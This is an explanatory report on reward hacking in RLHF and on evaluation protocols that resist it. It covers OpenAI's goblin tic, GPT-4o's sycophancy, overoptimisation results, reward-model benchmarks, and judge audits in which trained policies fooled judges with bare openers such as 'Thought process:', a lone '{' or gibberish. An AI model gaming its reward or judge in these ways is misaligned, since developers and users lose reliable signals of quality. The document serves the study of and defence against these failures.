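# Evaluation protocols that resist reward hacking in reward-model-based alignment

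## How a reward model trains a language model, and how the model learns to exploit it

Reward-model-based alignment trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can read every answer the model produces during training, so developers build an automatic scorer, called a reward model, and adjust the language model, called the policy, until its answers score higher. The score is called the proxy reward because it substitutes for a quality that nobody measures directly. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward in ways that its designers did not intend and that do not improve the answers. An evaluation protocol is the set of checks developers run to find out whether a rising score means better answers. Many of the usual checks reuse the same score.

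### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) traces a minor case in which the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI discovered this more or less by chance. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check.

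The numbers did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter until GPT-5.4, when mentions of creatures rose again and a second analysis found that they clustered in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality worked through a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) asking for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI had also designed a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, the signal scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI had intended to reward playfulness, but creature metaphors turned out to be an easy way to score as playful.

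OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblin mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this reinforces the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company resorted to a written instruction telling Codex, its coding tool, to avoid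 mentioning creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", which the public soon discovered.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested why a habit trained under one prompt can appear under other prompts. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering two small open models, four habits (including goblin mentions) and 15 system prompts, and measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the more closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). The models learned by imitation, so the result bears more directly on the fine-tuning half of OpenAI's loop than on the reward half. Still, it gives a reason to look for side effects under ordinary prompts as well as under the prompt where the reward applied.

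### From human comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of model answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer.

In one of their examples, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more cautious and more polite. The label doesn't show which of these properties led to the choice, so a reward model trained on many thousands of such labels can learn to reward all four.

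A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how good the answer is. Developers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and adding a layer that produces a single number. To connect that number to the annotators' choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

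Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 1-point lead gives 73%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted score.

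Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy anywhere that the score happened to be high, so developers add a penalty and maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised, so a small λ means aggressive optimisation. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't measure whether its answers are good. The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/λ). Actual training only approximates this solution, using sampled answers and many small updates, but *How to post-train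 on a surrogate* (2026) treats the same reweighting as the target of modern post-training pipelines generally.

Best-of-n sampling is a substitute for training that takes less compute. It samples n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Like training, it shifts the outputs away from the original policy's distribution, though by a limited amount. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the known upper bound on the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 nats for n = 64.

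### Judges and rubrics

Many developers now replace the reward model with a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third earns 7 out of 10. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) found rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

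DeepSeek has gone furthest in moving away from the older kind of reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped such models for hard-to-verify tasks and now uses rubric-guided data with a judge that reasons before it scores. The policy itself is the judge, and training improves its writing and judging together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and greatly reduces the need for human annotation. But because the same weights produce and score the answers, the model may well miss the same flaws in both roles.

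Different scoring methods have different flaws. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores fitted to human comparisons come to favour an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, while scores from a judge inherit that judge's biases. Automatic checks, such as unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, assess only the result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a sound derivation. With rubrics, a policy can satisfy a criterion's wording without fulfilling its purpose. Shan and Shao note, for example, that a policy can write that it has ensured safety without having done so.

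### Three answers and a flawed score

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The first is good, the second is mediocre, and the third is poor but happens to score well. The figures are invented. The reweighting rule is the one above, in the form that *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses to show how training amplifies a flawed score.

| Answer | True quality | Proxy score | Starting probability | Probability at λ = 0.05 | Probability at λ = 0.02 |
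|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.771 | 0.214 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.038 | 0.0001 |
| Poor but appealing | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.190 | 0.786 |

At the start, the mean proxy score is 0.478 and the mean true quality is 0.743. Moderate optimisation (λ = 0.05, KL divergence 0.68 nats) raises the proxy score to 0.561 and the quality to 0.793. Harder optimisation (λ = 0.02, KL divergence 2.71 nats) raises the proxy score further, to 0.621, but lowers the quality to 0.507, well below where it began.

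The scorer has the same error in both cases, but the error affects the result more in the harder case. The good answer is initially 24.5 times as likely as the poor one. In the moderate case, the poor answer's 0.09-point lead in score multiplies its relative odds by exp(0.09/0.05), about 6, so the good answer stays well ahead. In the harder case, the factor is exp(0.09/0.02), about 90, so the poor answer becomes more likely. The early gain comes from moving probability off the mediocre answer, which the scorer rates correctly, and the later loss comes from moving it onto the poor answer, the only one the scorer overrates.

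Best-of-n behaves much the same way. With four samples, the poor answer appears among the candidates 8% of the time, and mean quality rises to 0.844. With 64 samples, it appears 73% of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so mean quality falls to 0.537.

A policy can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes without having any notion of the scorer. Wahi points out that preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on those mistakes. A model may also come to treat its evaluator as something to satisfy, a tendency known as reward-seeking, but exploitation doesn't require this. Some errors do no harm. If a scorer scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly, so the policy gains nothing from the error.

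The stretch between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.02 is an example of overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Wahi's test for this compares two successive points in training and looks for a higher proxy reward together with lower quality on an independent measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. That sample is small, but the full run gave stronger evidence. On 320 held-out questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal phrasing.

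Reward hacking, broadly defined, includes more than overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a shift towards outputs that score well but degrade the true objective. Wahi reasonably objects that an exploit can be present in the outputs from the start, or can raise the score without changing quality. In one production system that Wahi describes, a judge's approval rate for the system's rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a new prompt introduced vocabulary that the judge tended to reward. Precision at the real task, identifying defects, did not change. The goblins look like a similar case, since OpenAI reported an odd style but no loss of accuracy. A protocol that checks only for falling quality would miss both cases.

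### What standard evaluation misses

Standard evaluation here means measuring the average reward on held-out prompts, the scorer's accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs, and the policy's win rate against a baseline under one judge. These are all sensible measurements, but each can look excellent while the policy exploits the scorer.

Held-out prompts can show whether the policy has merely memorised its training prompts, but not whether the scorer is right, because the same scorer grades the answers. In the three-answer example, the reward would rise from 0.478 to 0.621 on fresh prompts of the same kind. The problem is worse when the same score also determines which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) is reported. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on rubric rewards from one judge, evaluated ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts, and reported the one with the highest score. The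 paper acknowledges this selection and calls the resulting p-value descriptive. A second judge's grades pointed in the same direction, but that comparison used newly generated answers as well as a new judge, and the paper calls it inconclusive.

A model's accuracy can fall while its training reward rises. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent training run in which the reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had become more active and better at formatting its output.

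A benchmark of answer pairs tests the scorer directly. Each item holds a better and a worse answer to one prompt, and the scorer's accuracy is the share of items in which it ranks the better one higher. DeepSeek used such a test in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its model averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, a widely used set of pairs, and 89.6% with a majority vote over repeated judgements. DeepSeek then had the model use voting to give itself feedback on open-ended questions. But the pairs in a benchmark are fixed, while training moves the policy towards answers that were rare when the benchmark was assembled. In the example, the flawed scorer correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, but gets nearly every pair wrong when they are drawn from the policy at λ = 0.02.

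A win rate under one judge helps to the extent that the judge's mistakes differ from the scorer's, and there is often little reason to expect them to differ. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini supplies the judgements behind the reward, and GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same developer, judges the trained policy's answers. Two of the paper's benchmarks have versions that correct for length, and one of these also corrects for Markdown formatting. These corrections address known biases but leave any unknown ones that the two models share. In the example, a judge that ranked answers as the scorer does would have the λ = 0.02 policy beating the starting policy 94% of the time, counting ties as half, while a judge that ranked them by true quality would put the figure at 17%.

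Asking people does not automatically solve the problem either. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using, among other things, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the model became sycophantic. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests had seemed to like it. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. If it does, a test of whether users like the model would have the same flaw as the reward.

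### What a resistant protocol must specify

Developers first need to choose the prompts. These should include held-out prompts from the training distribution and prompts from conditions in which the reward never applied, since OpenAI's goblins next appeared in such conditions. Developers also need to specify the scorer's model, version, and instructions or rubric. They need to specify how strongly training will optimize against the scorer as well, because the scorer in the example was useful at one value of λ and harmful at another.

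The next step is an independent check, a measure of quality that is used neither to compute the reward nor to choose the checkpoint. This can be a correctness test where answers are verifiable. Elsewhere it may be a reference panel, a group of strong judges from different developers. The panel is still a proxy and can make the same mistakes as the reward model, so people have to judge a sample of the trained policy's answers and compare their verdicts with the check's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts in addition to the reward model's score, based on the scaling-law experiments on overoptimisation.

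The protocol also has to state how large a discrepancy in the check triggers a response, whether training then stops, which earlier checkpoint to restore, and who repairs the scorer. OpenAI had measured how often its models mentioned goblins by November 2025, but it traced the reward signal responsible only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

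## Choosing a reward model by tests that predict results after training

Developers usually choose a reward model, whether they train it themselves or download it, by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. The Allen Institute for AI established this approach in 2024 with RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

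But developers want a reward model that will produce a good policy, and accuracy on pairs predicts that only loosely. The pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, and accuracy counts every mistake equally. A reward model that misranks answers of nearly equal quality does little damage, but another with the same accuracy can ruin the policy by overrating one rare kind of answer, as in the three-answer example.

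### How loosely accuracy tracks the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured this problem early on in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They fine-tuned ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality, and the others as proxies. For each pairing, they calculated how much of the gold-trained policy's improvement the proxy-trained policy had achieved.

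Accuracy on RewardBench's items predicted this fairly well under best-of-n sampling, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 (1 means that two rankings agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated). Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the correlation was 0.61. Reward models with similar accuracy could behave very differently. Among proxies with roughly 70 to 80% accuracy, the share that caused overoptimisation went from hardly any to nearly all when a different model served as the gold reward.

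Wen and colleagues also modeled the proxy as the gold reward plus random noise. Their formulas imply that training against a reward model with 75% accuracy would raise true quality by half a point for each point of proxy reward gained, and training against one with 90% accuracy would raise it by about 0.9 of a point. Accuracy would then predict the results of training very well. The actual reward models deviated from this relationship, so some of their errors were probably systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

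Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 under best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 under PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. Taking the test answers from the policy to be trained brought no consistent benefit.

The choice of prompts mattered more. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with maths results, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code prompts. Under PPO, no category of prompts predicted maths results well, and the correlation was only 0.15 even for maths prompts.

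### Measuring overoptimisation directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, first measured how badly each reward model fails under optimisation, then looked for tests that would have predicted this with less compute. They chose maths problems because correctness is a clear standard of quality that avoids disagreement among annotators.

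Their measure starts with best-of-n. A policy writes up to 1,024 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard test set. The reward model picks its top-scoring answer from n of them, and the researchers record the true quality of that pick. Raising n moves the picks further from the starting policy. They plot quality against this distance, x, which is the square root of the KL divergence, and fit a curve of the form x(α − βx), which can rise and then fall. Let f(x) be the curve when the gold reward does the picking, and g(x) the curve when the reward model under test does. The degree of overoptimisation is

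γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx ÷ ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where k is the largest distance measured. A γ of 0 means that the reward model picks as well as the gold reward, and a γ of about 1 means that its picks are hardly better than random ones. If the area under f is 10 and the area under g is 4, with g below f throughout, γ is 0.6.

Kim and colleagues calculated γ for 14 public reward models. Nine score whole answers, and five, called process reward models, score each step of a solution. The answers came from two policies, the maths specialist MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With correctness as the gold reward, γ on the Mistral policy ranged from 0.416 to 0.994. The reward model with the lowest γ picked a correct answer from 64 candidates 56.2% of the time, and the one with the highest γ did so 26.2% of the time.

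γ predicts best-of-64 results on MATH500, which is unsurprising because it is calculated from best-of-n results on the same problems. It also predicted best-of-64 results on a separate set of Chinese exam questions, and results after PPO training, with an r² above 0.7. (r² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.) But computing γ takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so the researchers looked for a small test set that would give nearly the same information.

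### Sixteen ways to build a test set

The study tried 16 test designs, which differ in where the correct and wrong answers come from, how many there are per problem, and how the test counts a success. Strict scoring passes a problem only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Pairwise scoring measures the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If the correct answers score 8, 7 and 5 and the wrong ones 6, 3 and 2, the pairwise score is 8 out of 9 and the strict score is zero.

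The table gives the r² between each design's scores and γ, with correctness as the gold reward. "Rewritten" means that GPT-4o turned the human solution into a step-by-step one. "Mixed" answers come from a random selection of models.

| Design | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | GPT-4 base model | Single pair | 0.032 | 0.010 |
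| B | Human | Gemma 2 27B | Single pair | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| C | Human | Qwen1.5-7B | Single pair | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| D | Human | 1 mixed | Single pair | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| E | Rewritten | GPT-4 base model | Single pair | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| F | Rewritten | Gemma 2 27B | Single pair | 0.497 | 0.399 |
| G | Rewritten | Qwen1.5-7B | Single pair | 0.683 | 0.453 |
| H | Rewritten | 1 mixed | Single pair | 0.820 | 0.601 |
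| I | Rewritten | 3 styles of one answer | Strict | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| J | Rewritten | 3 mixed | Strict | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| K | 3 styles of one answer | 3 styles of one answer | Pairwise | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| L | 3 styles of one answer | 3 mixed | Pairwise | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| M | Rewritten | 9 mixed | Strict | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| N | Rewritten | 9 mixed | Pairwise | 0.854 | 0.637 |
| O | 3 mixed | 3 mixed | Strict | 0.943 | 0.841 |
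| P | 3 mixed | 3 mixed | Pairwise | 0.892 | 0.711 |

Scores on design A, the maths section of RewardBench, barely predict γ. On the Mistral policy, r² is 0.032, or 0.015 when a strong reward model replaces correctness as the gold reward. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on design A and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 66.4%, but the Qwen model's picks from 64 candidates were correct twice as often (52.8% against 26.2%). When the researchers replaced the human solutions with GPT-4o's rewritten versions and kept the same wrong answers, the OpenAssistant model's score fell to 20.2%. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so the model had probably been passing items because the human solutions were short.

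Kim and colleagues' first rule is therefore to make the correct and wrong answers alike in everything except correctness. Their second is to take answers from many models. When all the wrong answers came from one model, r² ranged from 0.497 to 0.752 depending on the model, whereas a random mixture gave 0.820 and a second draw gave 0.819. Their third rule is to make several comparisons per problem. Using three mixed wrong answers instead of one raised r² from 0.820 to 0.915, but using nine raised it only to 0.936.

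Using several versions of one wrong answer predicts results after training much less well than using several different wrong answers. Designs I and J both compare one correct answer with three wrong ones, but I uses a single wrong answer in concise, detailed and Markdown versions, and its r² is 0.214, against 0.915 for J. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest k that makes 240k a perfect cube, which is 900. All three style variants get the exponent of 2 wrong in the same way and give 450, while wrong answers from three different models give 120, 225 and 3, each through a different mistake. The style variants therefore test one error three times, but a policy in training may happen on any error that the reward model fails to detect. RM-Bench, which uses style variants of both the correct and the wrong answers (design K), does only somewhat better, with an r² of 0.408.

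The test design that tracks γ most closely is not necessarily the one that best predicts PPO results. The best predictor had an r² with those results of more than 0.83, while a design whose r² with γ was close to 0.9 reached only 0.74. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and advise using γ to check a test rather than as the goal. Their explanation is plausible. Best-of-n, on which γ is based, depends on which answer scores highest, so strict scoring suits it. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so getting most pairs in the right order may matter more.

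The evidence for that last finding is thin. The researchers could run PPO with only ten of the reward models on one policy and nine on the other. The ten trained Mistral policies all scored between 26.0% and 30.2% on MATH500, and with 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. The gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance, but the contrast between designs A and O is far too large for that.

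Most of the work is also on maths, with policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters and no very large reward models. A smaller trial on code and safety used nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling but not PPO. The new design (three correct and three wrong answers from various models, scored pairwise) predicted results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench in both areas, but its r² for safety was not statistically significant.

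### A benchmark checked against human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against the opinions of people who used the trained policies. The first part of the benchmark contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 strong models, with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 attempts at each by the same model. The right and wrong attempts look much alike, as they would in training.

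To test which scores predicted results after training, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing only the reward model. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one picked at random from its ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained each copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies blind for six days in September 2024 and cast 12,190 votes.

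All nine reward models were popular and did well on RewardBench. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B earned a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the starting policy. Four of the nine trained policies were rated slightly below the starting policy, including the one rated 1172, which was trained with by far the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Those four differences are within the margin of error, so it is safest to say that training with these four reward models did not improve the policy.

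Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ratings, partly because the researchers chose only high scorers, which left little real difference for the benchmark to detect. But a developer choosing from the top of a leaderboard is also comparing only high scorers.

Plain accuracy on the Arena pairs was the best predictor of results after training, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model on its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area, so strength elsewhere doesn't compensate. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 models correctly overall had almost no relationship with the results after training.

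How well accuracy predicts results after training depends heavily on which pairs it is measured on, which may explain why earlier work found it a poor predictor. The Arena pairs are natural answers to real prompts from many models, much as Kim and colleagues later recommended. They also reflect the tastes of Arena users, who later judged the policies, and this must have helped. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the vote-based scores predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness scores predicted them as well as before. The result is also limited because DPO here used only answers from the starting policy. PPO keeps generating new ones, so it gives the policy more opportunity to find a reward model's mistakes.

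### The successors to RewardBench

By late 2025 RewardBench had become too easy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, suggests that scores are now typically above 90% and that further gains make little difference to the trained policy. It also compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in otherwise identical training runs. Training with the largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark that corrects for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on competition maths than training with the smallest. Policies trained with the smallest tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers. Larger reward models seem to work better within one family, but the 340-billion-parameter model's poor results on Chatbot Arena make size an unreliable guide across families.

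*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which are less likely to appear in reward models' training data. In most sections the reward model must pick the one right answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

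The new benchmark also has a Ties section for questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives three correct colours scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, and the highest-scoring wrong answer 4.5. It ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but the gap among the correct colours (up to 0.4) is larger than the gap between the lowest-scoring correct colour and the wrong answer (0.1). Training would therefore push the policy towards a favourite colour more strongly than away from the mistake. The Ties score penalises this pattern, which an ordinary benchmark of pairs would miss.

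Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with best-of-n results but predict PPO results less well. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model should descend from the same base model as the policy. Otherwise the policy can turn out much worse, even if the reward model scored well. No leaderboard can reflect this, because the best reward model differs from one policy to the next.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took particular care to make the two answers in each pair alike. Each of the 2,830 pairs consists of answers by the same model to one user's question, one that meets that user's particular requirements and one that deliberately doesn't. Human raters gave both kinds at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the chosen answers about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model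 scored 75.94% in its best subject area.

The researchers also checked for shortcuts. Rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", identified the chosen answer 61 to 65% of the time. That is well above chance and close to the accuracy of several of the reward models, though the researchers consider it reassuring.

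The benchmark predicts training results only weakly, so Ma and colleagues go too far in calling it a faithful predictor. Over six reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations are higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks, but with six models neither is distinguishable from zero. InternLM2-1.8B, the reward model that ranked last on the benchmark, produced the second-best policy under both methods. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters and the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so some of the training may simply have been unstable.

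### Judges that reason before answering

Many newer scorers are judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They tend to do better on validation sets, the held-out pairs developers use to compare versions of a scorer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether these judges also train better policies. The task was creative writing, and the gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge that had learned from Reddit users' votes on stories. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate its preferences, with some judges reasoning first and others answering directly.

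At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct-answer judges did, but training with the direct-answer judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. Similarly, one reasoning judge had 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced a better policy.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking in policies trained with non-reasoning judges, while policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) compares an ordinary reward model with one that reasons before scoring. The policy trained with the reasoning model won 58.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary one and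 56.9% against the untrained policy, so training with the ordinary model apparently made the policy slightly worse.

The choice of gold judge may explain part of the disagreement. In the creative-writing experiments, the gold judge answers directly, and direct-answer judges trained the better policies. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, the gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, and reasoning judges did better. Judges of the same type may share preferences and blind spots. If so, each experiment partly measures how closely the training judges resemble the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. When they had a different judge compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from policies trained with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy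 the gold judge rated higher began with the same line.

So it remains unclear whether reasoning makes a judge better for training, but both sets of results suggest that choosing a judge by validation accuracy alone is risky. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly reports that judges trained on answers from models other than the policy improved on their own validation data but did not improve results on the actual task.

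### Building a test set

These findings suggest the following procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

1. Collect prompts like those that training will use, and sort them by category. Leave out any that will later serve to evaluate the policy.
2. Gather answers to each prompt from many models, including the starting policy. Label them with a correctness check where one exists and with human judgements elsewhere. Keep at least three good and three bad answers per prompt, and drop prompts that nearly every answer gets right or wrong.
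3. Compare the lengths and formatting of the good and bad answers. Then train a simple classifier on style alone. If it can tell good from bad much better than chance, rebalance the set. Rewording some answers without changing their meaning, as the benchmark reWordBench does, gives a further check.
4. Add some prompts with several equally good answers, and check that the reward model separates good from bad more widely than it separates the good answers from one another.
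5. Report both strict and pairwise scores. Strict scores matter more for best-of-n, and pairwise scores probably matter more for PPO. Give the result for the weakest category as well as the average.
6. Use the scores only to draw up a shortlist. Prefer candidates that share the policy's base model, and include earlier checkpoints of the same reward model, since the most accurate one may not train the best policy.
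7. Run best-of-n on the starting policy with each candidate on the shortlist, and measure the quality of the picks by a check that is independent of all the candidates. Then put the best two or three through short training runs with the algorithm and KL penalty planned for the full run, and choose between them by the same independent check.

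## Auditing a judge before training for the flaw a model will find first

A judge can do well on a carefully built test set and still accept an answer with nothing in it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and output yes or no. Partway through, the answers shrank to under 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

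The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of problems on which a judge accepts the string as a correct answer. On grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. On harder maths problems, Claude 4 accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time.

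Some obvious remedies failed. Larger judges were often worse than mid-sized ones. Asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to reason first, and taking a majority vote of five verdicts, raised its average false-positive rate on the grade-school problems from 12.8% to 87.6%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked well for maths but much less well for general reasoning. The best remedy was to fine-tune the judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the opening sentence of an answer and labelled as wrong. This brought the false-positive rate close to zero for all ten strings on most of the test sets without reducing the judge's agreement with people.

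Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that making a judge more accurate can make it easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check maths answers. Of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the judge recognised 62% after fine-tuning, up from 49%. But when they trained a policy against this judge, the policy's reward surged after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's grades for its answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to reply with a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

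Huang and colleagues built 13 families of such patterns and tried them on many judges. The untuned version of their own judge also did badly, accepting empty symbols 23.6% of the time (29.5% after tuning). Yet the policy they trained against the untuned judge never exploited its flaws. They suspected the policy was too weak to find them. Developers can't tell from a list of the answers a judge wrongly accepts which ones a policy will learn to give.

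### Multiplying two rates

Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore measure both before training starts.

1. List the patterns to look for. They used Huang and colleagues' 13 families and added reasoning openers such as "Thought process:". For each family they chose one exact string, because a judge's false-positive rate on a single string can differ from the family's average by as much as 67 percentage points.
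2. Measure the judge's false-positive rate on each string. They submitted each one as the answer to 471 maths problems, using the same prompt and settings that the judge would have during training.
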